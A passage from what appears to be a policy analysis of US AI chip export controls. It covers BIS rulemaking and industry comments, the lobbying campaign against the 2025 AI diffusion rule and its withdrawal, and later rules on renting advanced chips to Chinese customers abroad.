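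The new performance measure is harder to classify. The word "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry, so two honest engineers could give the same chip different scores. Any clear definition would have fixed that, but different definitions would have allowed different chips to be exported. If BIS had counted speeds for sparse data, the H100's score would have been twice as high. There may be good technical reasons for leaving those speeds out, since many AI models can't use the sparse mode without extra work. But BIS settled the definition with a committee whose members included companies that would gain from a lenient one, and it has not published the committee's advice.

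BIS's reference to revising the "control parameters" also doesn't make clear whether ISTAC discussed the limits themselves. If it did, the committee either didn't foresee the H20 or failed to persuade BIS to prevent it.

Gaming cards as a group ended up more restricted than they had been in 2022, although their treatment looks most like a concession. The interconnect test had kept them out of the original rule. When BIS dropped that test, it had to exempt them some other way or start restricting ordinary consumer products. The exemption it chose was generous compared with the rule it might have written, but it covered only the weaker cards. For the strongest, which Nvidia had previously been free to sell, BIS introduced a notice procedure.

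Companies can also use the notice procedure for some of the less powerful data center chips. In 2023 BIS said the purpose was to let officials assess the risk these chips posed, and it did not credit the idea to any commenter. A year later BIS told GAO it had created the procedure to reduce disruption to companies' supply chains. Both explanations may be accurate. Companies had submitted 66 notices by the time of GAO's audit, so at least some preferred the procedure to applying for a license.

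BIS gave up almost nothing on data center chips. It kept the performance limit of 4,800 and dropped only the second condition. Every data center chip that had needed a license for China therefore still needed one, except any borderline chip that scored lower under the new definition. BIS also extended the license requirement to many more countries to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through third parties.

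### Published answers, temporary licenses and more repairs

BIS answered some of the companies' questions in less than a year. On October 28, 2022, three weeks after releasing the rule, it posted a first set of questions and answers on its website. It explained, for example, that each building counted as a separate chip plant and that the rule did not cover plants that only package or test finished chips. In January 2023, it published more answers about what work Americans could do for Chinese chipmakers, and it wrote them into the regulations that October. The association had asked BIS to do this because companies would rather rely on a regulation than on a web page.

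The questions exposed errors quickly. On November 2, less than four weeks after the rule came out, Kendler (2022), the official in charge, answered several from ISTAC's industry members in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*. One was whether a control on makers of chipmaking equipment in China applied only to Chinese companies. She said that BIS had intended to restrict Chinese companies, but that "as written" the control covered foreign ones too. She suggested that the public comment on it.

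She also told the committee that BIS had based the rule on national security and foreign policy, not on economic considerations. BIS officials later told GAO that they had consulted ISTAC about how to minimize market disruption. Both statements can be true if economics affected the rule's details but not its aim.

BIS could amend the rule quickly when it wanted to. In its early answers, BIS said the China-specific requirements did not apply to Macau, which it treated as a separate destination. It added Macau to the controls in January 2023, before the comment period had ended. The A800 was already on sale, so BIS could have changed the interconnect limit in the same update. That change took nine more months, and waiting for comments can't fully explain the delay. But adding a destination is much easier than agreeing on a new limit, which took the departments months.

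Temporary licenses gave some companies more time. The 2022 rule included a temporary general license, which any qualifying company could use without applying, for limited manufacturing work in China on goods meant for use elsewhere. The association also cited press reports that BIS had sent private letters to four multinational chip plants in China, letting them receive restricted goods for another year. It asked for a public license lasting at least two years, because suppliers couldn't see the letters and didn't know what they could ship. BIS added another temporary general license in 2023. These measures mainly protected supply chains and did not let Nvidia sell its best AI chips to Chinese customers.

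The 2023 revision also needed corrections. In one reply BIS stated that stand-alone data storage was not a component of a computer, then in the next sentence that it counted as one under the same control. Two other replies were inconsistent about which category of computer a correction covered. The association commented again in January 2024, in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024). BIS issued corrections that April, and the association responded with *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024). In October 2024, two years after the first rule, BIS was still working through comments on the second round.

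GAO sorted the companies' difficulties into ten categories, including unclear wording, complexity, compliance costs, lost business and too little time to prepare. It drew them from interviews and BIS's summaries of 145 comments. The docket for the 2022 rule held only 49 comments, so GAO must have counted separate points rather than letters. Some companies had stopped exporting until they understood what was legal. Others had hired outside lawyers, or dropped customers they thought BIS might worry about. The people GAO interviewed did not agree on which problem was worst.

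GAO interviewed four chip companies, a lawyer whom companies had hired and two industry associations, and none of its ten categories concerns a control that was too weak. This fits GAO's purpose, which was to study compliance rather than assess whether the rules worked. But an agency that learned about its rules only from such complaints would hear a lot about restrictions that were too broad and almost nothing about gaps. BIS's 78 topics have the same bias. By the extended deadline, the A800 had been on the market for more than two months, but the companies best able to explain how little its slower interconnect mattered had no reason to submit comments about it.

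### Early consultation and stockpiling

Industry argues that officials should consult companies before issuing a rule, because companies know things officials don't and can find errors before they do any damage. The record from 2022 supports this. Outsiders found undefined terms, an accidental license requirement and a provision that applied to the wrong companies. They would probably have found these errors before publication if they had been given a few weeks with a draft. One commenter wrote that, shortly after publishing the rule, BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on it.

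BIS agreed that consulting industry beforehand can reduce unintended consequences, but objected that announcing a control in advance gives buyers time to stock up. It argued that if the 2022 rule had taken effect after a six-month delay, Chinese companies could have bought key chipmaking equipment and stockpiled parts for future supercomputers. A draft rule carries the same risk, because buyers can learn from it what to order and roughly how long they have. As a compromise, BIS delayed most of the 2023 changes by 30 days but kept the option of acting sooner.

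The stockpiling argument is convincing for equipment, which was BIS's own example, but weaker for AI chips. The August 2022 letters already covered Nvidia's and AMD's leading chips, so BIS could have relied on them while it sought public comment on a general limit. Chinese customers could not have stockpiled A100s that Nvidia had no permission to ship. The letters did not cover every supplier, but Nvidia dominated the market. A draft rule would also have revealed the proposed limits to Nvidia's designers, but they already knew the outline of the test.

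BIS could also have given its advisory committees more time to review the rule in private. The association understood that BIS had sought their views on the 2022 rule in a "highly irregular and compressed timeframe". It thought more time might be enough for some rules, but that semiconductor rules were too complex for the committees to handle. A longer confidential review would have carried less risk of stockpiling than a public draft, though many committee members work for companies that would profit from a last rush of orders.

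Earlier comments probably would not have stopped the A800 if only chip companies and their lawyers had sent them. Nvidia stood to gain from the interconnect limit, and a rival such as AMD might have hoped to use it too. An academic researcher who trained large models, or an engineer at a national laboratory, could have warned BIS that software would make up for much of the lost speed. The benefit of publishing a draft rule therefore depends a lot on whether people like that respond. Several of the companies GAO interviewed still wanted BIS to return to proposed rules, and BIS officials said they might keep using interim ones.

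### Whose comments change US rules

Research on other agencies suggests that written comments usually benefit business. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

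The BIS docket fits this pattern in some ways. Businesses and trade associations raised most of the detailed points, and BIS adopted many of their corrections. Commenters who wanted tighter controls mostly received sympathy rather than changes. When one complained that American investors were helping China's chip industry, BIS pointed to a separate executive order. When another warned that Chinese users could rent computing power abroad, BIS said it shared the concern and asked for more comments.

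However, industry lost on the main question, as the 2023 rule restricted more chips in more countries. The agencies in the Yackees' study were choosing a final rule after publishing a proposal, and they faced more risk in court than BIS did. The White House and three other departments were also pressing BIS to be stricter. Companies could use comments to correct the text of the controls, but to change the policy, they had to persuade people above BIS.

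## The campaign against the diffusion rule

Companies had used written comments to correct earlier chip rules, which then stayed in force, but they wanted to get rid of the diffusion rule, or at least its main limits. They argued against it in blog posts and letters to the White House. BIS issued the rule in January 2025, in the last full week of the Biden administration. Four months later, the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule.

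### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement depending on the buyer. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule was mainly meant to stop China from getting chips and AI models through other countries, and to make sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", with the most advanced training kept in the United States.

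Exporters could ship to 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, without a license. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among these allies. China, Russia and other countries of concern faced a presumption of denial. About 140 countries fell between these groups, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland.

BIS planned to limit the total computing power that went to the middle group. The limits in the table come from the rule's text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy. They are measured in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a national cap of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H100s.

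| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no license | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, if the country's government gives security assurances | Up to double the national cap | 100,000 |
| "National" approved status | Per company and country, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
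| "Universal" approved status, for companies based in the US or an allied country | 25% of the company's own computing power in the whole middle group, and 7% in any one country | Depends on the company |

Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further licenses. Small orders and approved companies' chips did not count toward the cap. American companies with universal status had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

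For scale, DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A national cap would have covered about 24 such clusters. A single buyer could have gotten most of one every year as a small order, just by certifying that it was within the limit.

Approved companies had to meet strict security standards and send BIS a count of their chips in each building every six months. The rule also covered the weights (trained parameters) of the most powerful closed AI models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives the threshold as 10^26 computing operations in training. Developers could still publish a model's weights.

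### What 7% meant for Oracle in Malaysia

In October 2024, the cloud company Oracle announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia. It did not say how many chips that would buy. If half of the money went to AI computing, at $50,000 for each H100 including its share of the server, network and building, Oracle would install about 65,000 H100s.

With universal status, Oracle could have put no more than 7% of its computing power in Malaysia. To put the planned 65,000 H100 equivalents there, it would have needed about 930,000 worldwide (65,000 ÷ 0.07). If it had owned only 500,000, it could have put up to 35,000 in Malaysia, a little over half the planned number. It could have put at most 125,000 in all middle-group countries combined and 250,000 outside the United States.

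But Oracle could have applied for national status in Malaysia, which would have allowed it about 80,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2025, enough for the whole project. BIS might have asked Malaysia's government for assurances first, and Oracle would have had to apply again for each additional country. This was far from a ban, though the process would have been slow for a company with data centers in dozens of countries.

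### The campaign before publication

Oracle attacked the rule before it was official. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the company, had seen a leaked draft of more than 200 pages. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) compared the rule to the Clipper chip, a failed 1990s government encryption plan. He argued that countries denied American chips would buy from Huawei and rent from Alibaba. He also argued that buyers could make up for any weakness in Chinese chips by using more of them, which he called "Mario's Law" because GPUs began as chips for video games.

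Mario's Law is a good argument against limiting the speed of a single chip, but a weaker one against the diffusion rule, which added up the computing power of all the chips a country received.

The next day, December 20, five trade associations sent the letter published as SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). The signers included the Semiconductor Industry Association and groups representing software and internet companies. They addressed it to President Biden's chief of staff and national security adviser, evidently because they thought the White House would make the decision, and sent the Commerce Secretary a copy.

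The associations warned that the caps would make American companies lose foreign markets and push those countries toward Chinese suppliers. They also doubted that the rule could be enforced, because exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors, and BIS lacked the staff to run a global licensing system. The staffing objection was fair, given how little the agency's licensing unit had grown, but it could equally have been a reason to give BIS more money.

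The published rule addressed part of the complaint about adding up sales. BIS would keep the running total for each country itself and announce on its website when a country reached its cap. For small orders, the exporter could rely on a certificate from the buyer. It is not publicly known whether the letter led BIS to write the rule this way.

In January, Glueck (2025) criticized the rule's complexity in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, counting eight new or obscure acronyms. He said the rule would shrink the world chip market for American firms by 80%, but he gave no calculation for that figure, and the rule would have capped chip sales to the middle group of countries rather than banned them. He also objected that companies would have only 60 days to comply.

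The rule BIS released on January 13 gave companies 120 days to comply. This was the clearest improvement for industry over the draft, and it left the decision on enforcement to the next president. But the final version shortened the list of allies, moving Poland and Switzerland to the middle group.

### Nvidia's statement of January 13

Nvidia responded the same day with a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and said it would do nothing for American security. The company praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership", a week before Trump took office again.

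Nvidia had previously been more careful. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) noted that the company usually left public arguments about policy to its trade associations. In December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had avoided criticizing new controls on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia's lobbying spending in Washington was still small, at $90,000 in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023.

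Nvidia said the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming PCs, a complaint that does not match the rule's text well. An exception let exporters send chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers to any country outside the restricted group without a license. The caps were for data center chips, though Nvidia could still object to the extra rules around gaming cards.

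The White House and the companies also disagreed about whether the government had consulted industry. The White House said it had talked to industry, Congress and foreign governments over the previous ten months. Glueck said there had been no consultation at all. Both sides may have been describing the same meetings, if officials discussed the general idea with companies without showing them the draft. Companies that learned of the caps from a leak would not have called that consultation. The companies had the draft for weeks before publication, but no official way to suggest changes.

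### Oracle wants a new start, Microsoft wants changes

After Trump took office, Oracle and Microsoft asked him for different things. In *America Last*, Glueck (2025) called on the government to withdraw the whole rule and publish a proposal for industry to comment on before it took effect.

Glueck argued from the percentages that most countries would get nothing from companies with universal status. A company could put up to 25% of its computing power in the middle group and no more than 7% in any one country, so it could reach the maximum in only about three and a half countries (25 ÷ 7 = 3.57). The division is correct, but few companies would want to put the maximum in every country they entered. The calculation also leaves out small orders, the national caps and national status, which his three posts mention only as an acronym.

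He made a stronger point about how the percentages worked. If Oracle installed more chips in the United States, even for video games, it could send more abroad. But a given number of chips in Malaysia is equally dangerous no matter how many Oracle owns in Texas, so the formula made little sense purely as a defense against smuggling. It was a reasonable way to keep most computing power in America, the rule's other purpose, but that is closer to industrial policy than to what most people would call an export control.

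Glueck also found what may have been a serious mistake in the rule. Approved data centers had to follow security requirements "associated with FedRAMP High", a US standard for cloud services that hold sensitive government data. According to Glueck, that standard requires data centers to be under US jurisdiction, so no foreign data center could meet it. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, because the rule was supposed to allow approval of foreign data centers. The rule's wording was loose enough that BIS could have waived the jurisdiction requirement, but companies would have needed to know that before they spent money on construction.

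In a February 27 post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for the rule to be amended. Microsoft wanted to abolish the caps and the middle group but keep the security standards for data centers and the restrictions on how customers could use them. The trade associations had used Commerce's weakness as an argument against the rule, but Microsoft wanted the agency to have enough resources to run the system.

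Microsoft could accept more of the rule than Oracle could. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and expected most of its computing power to remain there. It would also have met demanding security standards more easily than a small competitor. Its proposal suited its own interests, but if the danger was that chips would end up in China, the standards addressed it more directly than a cap on chip exports to Poland did.

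### Foreign governments

Microsoft cited other countries' complaints to support its request. Smith had just announced a $700 million investment with Poland's prime minister in Warsaw, and wrote that Polish leaders were asking why the US had put their country in a lower tier. A newspaper in the United Arab Emirates reported his post as a request on behalf of the Gulf. Combs (2025), in *Microsoft urges Trump to loosen AI chip restrictions for UAE, Saudi Arabia*, listed the Emirates, India and Saudi Arabia among the countries that wanted more chips.

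Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which Trump was about to visit, were also "lobbying hard" for looser limits before the rule's May deadline, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*.

### The case for the rule

Supporters of the rule argued that because almost everyone wanted American chips, the United States could ask for something in return, such as better security against theft and smuggling. If the government waited until other suppliers had caught up, it would have less to bargain with. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the research organization RAND, examined the rule as an attempt to build an AI ecosystem led by the United States.

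The White House also argued that few buyers would notice the caps, because the great majority of orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations, were small enough to need no license. Glueck had dismissed the draft's small-order exemption as "essentially a null set". He was thinking of cloud companies, which buy most of the chips but in a few very large orders, so an exemption that covered most orders could still do little for them.

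The White House overstated its case when it said that "no restrictions" applied to chip sales to allies. Buyers in allied countries had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to unapproved countries. American cloud companies with universal status could put no more than half of their computing power abroad, including in allied countries such as Britain and Japan.

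Anthropic, which develops AI models, was the most prominent company to support the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on April 29, near the end of the comment period, Anthropic asked the government to keep and strengthen the rule. It warned that delay would give China time to smuggle chips through other countries. Goldman noted that the Wall Street Journal had already described a network smuggling Nvidia chips into China, partly through sellers in Singapore.

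Glueck thought worries about diversion were unfounded, because cloud companies know where their chips are and earn money from them. This argument is convincing for a data center that Oracle runs itself, but less so for chips that a little-known company buys from a distributor. It also doesn't address Chinese customers who rent the chips without moving them. Withdrawing the rule appeared to reopen that gap, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

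Anthropic had its own commercial interests, since it buys computing power instead of selling chips and competes with Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek. Its comment was still useful to BIS, which could compare it with Nvidia's and Oracle's claims. When the whole chip industry wants the same outcome, a large customer with different interests may be one of the few companies able to challenge it.

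### Could China have supplied the chips?

Nearly every opponent predicted that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Oracle and Microsoft compared AI to mobile networks, where Huawei had won much of the world market with cheaper equipment. If they were right, the rule would have cost American companies sales without limiting anyone's access to AI.

Anthropic's comment compared the chips. The performance figures are for 16-bit numbers:

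| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Power, watts | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

Huawei's newest chip, the 910C, did half as much work per watt as Nvidia's. Anthropic treated this as a major weakness, but it might not matter to a country with plenty of cheap energy. The 910C was about 79% as fast as an H100, so about 63,000 of them would have matched a national cap of 50,000 H100s. On performance alone, Glueck was right that buyers could make up the difference with more chips. They would still have had trouble with Huawei's software, which Anthropic described as years behind.

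Huawei's bigger problem was making enough chips. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20% of one earlier Ascend model's output was free of defects. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. If all 200,000 had been 910Cs and Huawei had exported them, they would have equaled about 158,000 H100s, enough to fill three countries' caps.

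Chinese companies' demand for American chips suggests the same shortage. In early 2025 they were placing huge orders for the slowed-down H20, and in November 2026 the US was still writing rules to stop them from renting American chips abroad. If Huawei had had many good chips to spare, these companies would probably have bought them first.

The claim that China would soon take over these markets looks wrong for 2025. The companies argued more convincingly that, in the longer term, a lasting cap would give foreign governments a reason to pay for Chinese chips, and Huawei could use the money to build factories. Companies never had to comply with the caps, so nobody can tell how many countries would have turned to Chinese chips. BIS planned to review the caps every year for the period after 2027, and could have raised them if Chinese exports began to grow.

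The government could examine this claim without Nvidia's help. Kessler's figure, the government's own estimate of Huawei's production, was evidence against the companies' warnings, but he gave it a month after the government had announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

### Did the rule favor the largest cloud companies?

Some analysts argued that the rule would help the biggest American cloud companies at everyone else's expense. According to Glueck, officials who supported the rule agreed, and claimed to be protecting those companies from foreign competition. He replied that the help was unnecessary.

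The rule's percentage limits favored large companies. A company with 3 million H100s could have put 210,000 of them in a single middle-group country, while one with 100,000 could have put 7,000 there. Security audits and reports would have cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Only companies based in the United States or an allied country could get universal status, so a cloud provider from India or the Emirates would have had to apply country by country.

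The rule gave the American giants an advantage in building a global network, but that foreign provider might have done better within its own country. With national status, it could have had 320,000 H100s there by 2027. An American company would have needed about 4.6 million H100s worldwide to place that many there under the 7% limit.

The rule protected large cloud companies from foreign rivals, but they opposed it because that protection was worth less to them than the sales they expected to lose under the caps. Oracle was also smaller than Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a limit based on a company's total size gave it less room to grow abroad. Nvidia would have sold fewer chips to new customers and depended more on a few large ones, including Google, which makes its own AI chips. There is no evidence in this record that the cloud companies asked for the advantages the rule gave them.

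### Why the administration withdrew it

On May 7, 2025, news reports said that the administration would scrap the rule, and Nvidia's shares rose about 3%. A spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the rule "overly complex" and "overly bureaucratic". BIS formally announced the decision on May 13, two days before companies would have had to comply, and Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

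The companies had given all three reasons in their posts and letters. This shows that officials agreed with the companies, but by then officials could also have read the arguments in the newspapers.

The Biden White House received the associations' letter in December, heard the main objections and published the rule anyway, with fewer allies than in the draft. The Trump administration heard much the same arguments, along with new claims about DeepSeek's R1 model, and dropped the rule. Without the change of president, the campaign would probably have won only longer deadlines and corrections, as earlier comments had, and perhaps higher caps.

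But the new administration did not give Nvidia everything it wanted. In April it had restricted the H20, which cost the company billions of dollars. It also kept the idea of licensing chips worldwide. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, US scraps Biden administration’s curb on AI chip exports* (2025) reported that officials were considering a global licensing system with a separate agreement for each country, perhaps as part of trade talks.

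That plan makes Gulf diplomacy a plausible cause as well, because fixed caps would have left Trump with less to offer Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Jenner & Block also expected new restrictions to serve as leverage in trade and other negotiations. Exports of advanced chips to both Gulf countries had required licenses since the 2023 revision and still did after the withdrawal, so the president could decide how many chips each would get and what to ask for in return.

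The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The announcement came in the week of Trump's trip, but the compliance deadline fell in the same week, so officials had to act by then whether or not he traveled.

The rule's faults made it easy to attack. It was long, and it treated Israel the same way as Yemen. Approved companies had to file two sets of half-yearly reports, one due in January and July and the other in February and August. But these faults could be corrected, and Microsoft had outlined one way to do it. They better explain why an administration would want to change the rule than why it would abandon it without a replacement ready.

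The change of president therefore seems to have mattered most. The companies gave the new administration a ready-made argument against the rule and showed that few large firms would defend it, while the Gulf governments gave the administration a reason to prefer individual deals. This influence did not require BIS to depend on Nvidia for technical facts. The main dispute was about foreign markets, Chinese factories and diplomacy, so fifty more chip engineers at the agency would probably not have changed the outcome.

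### No replacement

BIS promised to publish a regulation formally ending the rule and to issue a new one later. On February 26, 2026, it sent the White House budget office a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) identified the draft as a continuation of the diffusion rule under a new title. BIS had earlier said it would rescind only "portions" of the old rule and create a more streamlined system.

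The draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Glueck had called the same requirement in the diffusion rule a break with decades of policy. Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, about two weeks after submitting it. An official said only that the discussions had been preliminary, so it isn't clear whether companies had objected again.

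The old rule was still in the regulations. At Senator Warren's request, GAO examined whether BIS could suspend it with a press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded in May that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress.

The law firm Pillsbury warned its clients that the diffusion rule therefore remained legally in effect. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a company that relied on the press release could in theory face penalties from a later administration. Companies had complained in 2024 that the rule would create uncertainty, and its withdrawal left them with a different kind of uncertainty, though few would have preferred the caps.

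Later that month, BIS had to explain that its non-enforcement policy had limits. Exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, as they had since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The November 2026 rule, which replaced most of the old text, dealt with computing power for Chinese companies and did not bring back national caps.

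BIS also lost the half-yearly counts of chips in approved data centers. Companies would have reported these numbers themselves, but outside auditors would have checked the companies' security every year, and BIS could have inspected their records and compared them with what Nvidia said it had shipped.

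## Cloud providers and the renting of chips to Chinese customers

The diffusion rule would also have restricted how much computing power Chinese companies could use through foreign data centers. The Congressional Research Service noted that this restriction disappeared when BIS dropped the rule. No general limit replaced it for 18 months, so a Chinese AI developer that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally pay to use them in a Malaysian data center.

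### Why renting was not exporting

Export controls were written for items that move from one country to another. When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia. The company sends programs and data to them over the internet and gets the results back.

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power remotely was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated software similarly, so a foreigner could use a program on an American server if they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

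Restricting chip exports but not rentals made more sense before AI chips. For training a model, a rented cluster of A100s is about as good as an owned one. iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

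Renting has one advantage over selling for the US government, because a provider can cut off a customer at short notice, while the government can't switch off a chip that has been sold to China. A government that wanted some Chinese business without losing all control might reasonably prefer rentals to sales, provided it knew who was renting.

### What the provider knows

A chip shipment leaves records with the seller, the carrier and customs officials, but when chips are rented, the cloud provider holds most of the records, including the contract, the payments, and how many chips the customer reserved and for how long.

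A cloud provider can use its billing records to estimate how much computation a customer used to train a model. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own H800s. If it had rented them, the provider would have billed it for 2,048 chips running for about 57 days, or 2.788 million chip-hours. An H800 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips averaged 40% of that, the run took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The provider could have made this estimate from its invoices, while BIS would have had to wait for DeepSeek to publish a report.

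A cloud provider can't easily see what a customer is using its chips for. Thousands of linked chips running steadily for weeks suggest that the customer is training an AI model, but to be sure, the provider would have to look at the customer's code and data, which may be encrypted. The provider may also be wrong about who the customer is if a reseller or shell company signed the contract.

### The 2024 proposal to identify customers

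In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department relied on emergency economic powers, a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and a 2023 executive order on AI. It issued the rule as an ordinary proposal, unlike the chip rules.

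Cloud providers had good grounds to object to the customer checks. Checking every foreign customer means collecting personal details from many people who rent a small server for a website, and foreign privacy laws may restrict what a provider can do with those details. The checks cost money and applied only to American companies and their resellers, so a customer who disliked them could go to a foreign provider with its own Nvidia chips. Providers can also count chip-hours much more easily than they can tell whether a model would be useful to hackers.

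Under the proposal, a provider with a good enough program for deterring abuse could be exempted from the identity checks. Large cloud companies could run such a program more easily than their smaller rivals because they had bigger security teams. Microsoft had argued in 2023 that providers of computing for powerful AI should know their customers.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the 2023 order set the threshold for training reports at 10^26 operations, about 25 times the estimate for V3. A Chinese developer could therefore have rented enough chips to train a model like V3 without anyone having to report it, although the identity checks would still have applied.

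Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which rested on the 2021 order. In the meantime, providers kept their own practices for screening customers, and BIS got no regular reports about large training runs.

### The remote-access bills

Congress tried to settle whether BIS could regulate rentals. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act on April 7, 2025, according to the unofficial site Congress.wiki, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can control, alongside exports and transfers within a foreign country. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS could exercise this power if the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security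 or foreign policy.

Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republican sponsors of the Senate version, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democratic sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, so party politics was evidently not the main obstacle. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief, supported the bill but argued that the Senate text defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that the bill and a related one would probably slow AI development in the United States as well as abroad.

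Neither warning is easy to assess, because the bill would give BIS a power without specifying exactly how to use it. A license requirement for large clusters would affect few customers, while one for every rented GPU would affect many. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) told companies to expect more checks on customers and more records of individual transactions. Cloud providers would do that work, so they had more reason than Nvidia to care about the details.

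Latham & Watkins, another law firm, wrote that BIS had been trying for 15 years to clarify how its rules applied to cloud computing. For most of that time, providers could base their plans on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

### The May 2026 guidance

On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance on a different route, in which a Chinese company buys chips through a subsidiary it sets up in Singapore or Malaysia. Such sales still needed a license.

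Companies had some excuse for being unsure whether they needed a license. As Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) explains, the diffusion rule had moved the license requirement from one part of the regulations to another. When BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule, compliance staff at distributors and assemblers asked whether the license requirement had been dropped too. BIS answered that the requirement had applied all along, which left companies that had assumed otherwise liable for past sales.

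An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had circulated in Washington two days earlier. Officials then argued among themselves over whether their own policy had created a gap and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Southeast Asia, according to Tech Times's account of Bloomberg's reporting.

If BIS did miss the problem until the memo appeared, it failed at oversight, but that hardly shows that it depended on industry for technical expertise. BIS could understand its own regulations without Nvidia's help, though it would have needed the companies' sales records to learn whether anyone had taken advantage of the confusion.

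The guidance also did not cover rentals. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore needed a license to buy a cluster, but a Singaporean company could buy the same cluster and rent it to ByteDance. The guidance made buying riskier, which gave Chinese companies another reason to rent.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on November 19 controls the chips rather than the rental contract. A supplier needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data center is located, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described it as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

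The threshold is 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to exceed it. Nvidia's newer GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000, based on the figures in Anthropic's comment, so about 300 of them reach the threshold.

A Chinese developer that rented 757 H100s as a data center's only Chinese customer could do V3's 2.788 million chip-hours of training in 153 days, if the chips ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's did. The limit would stretch a two-month job to five months. That is a handicap in a fast-moving field, and a much greater one for the larger models developers now train. But the threshold measures only the size of the cluster, so a developer willing to wait can still do a lot of computing.

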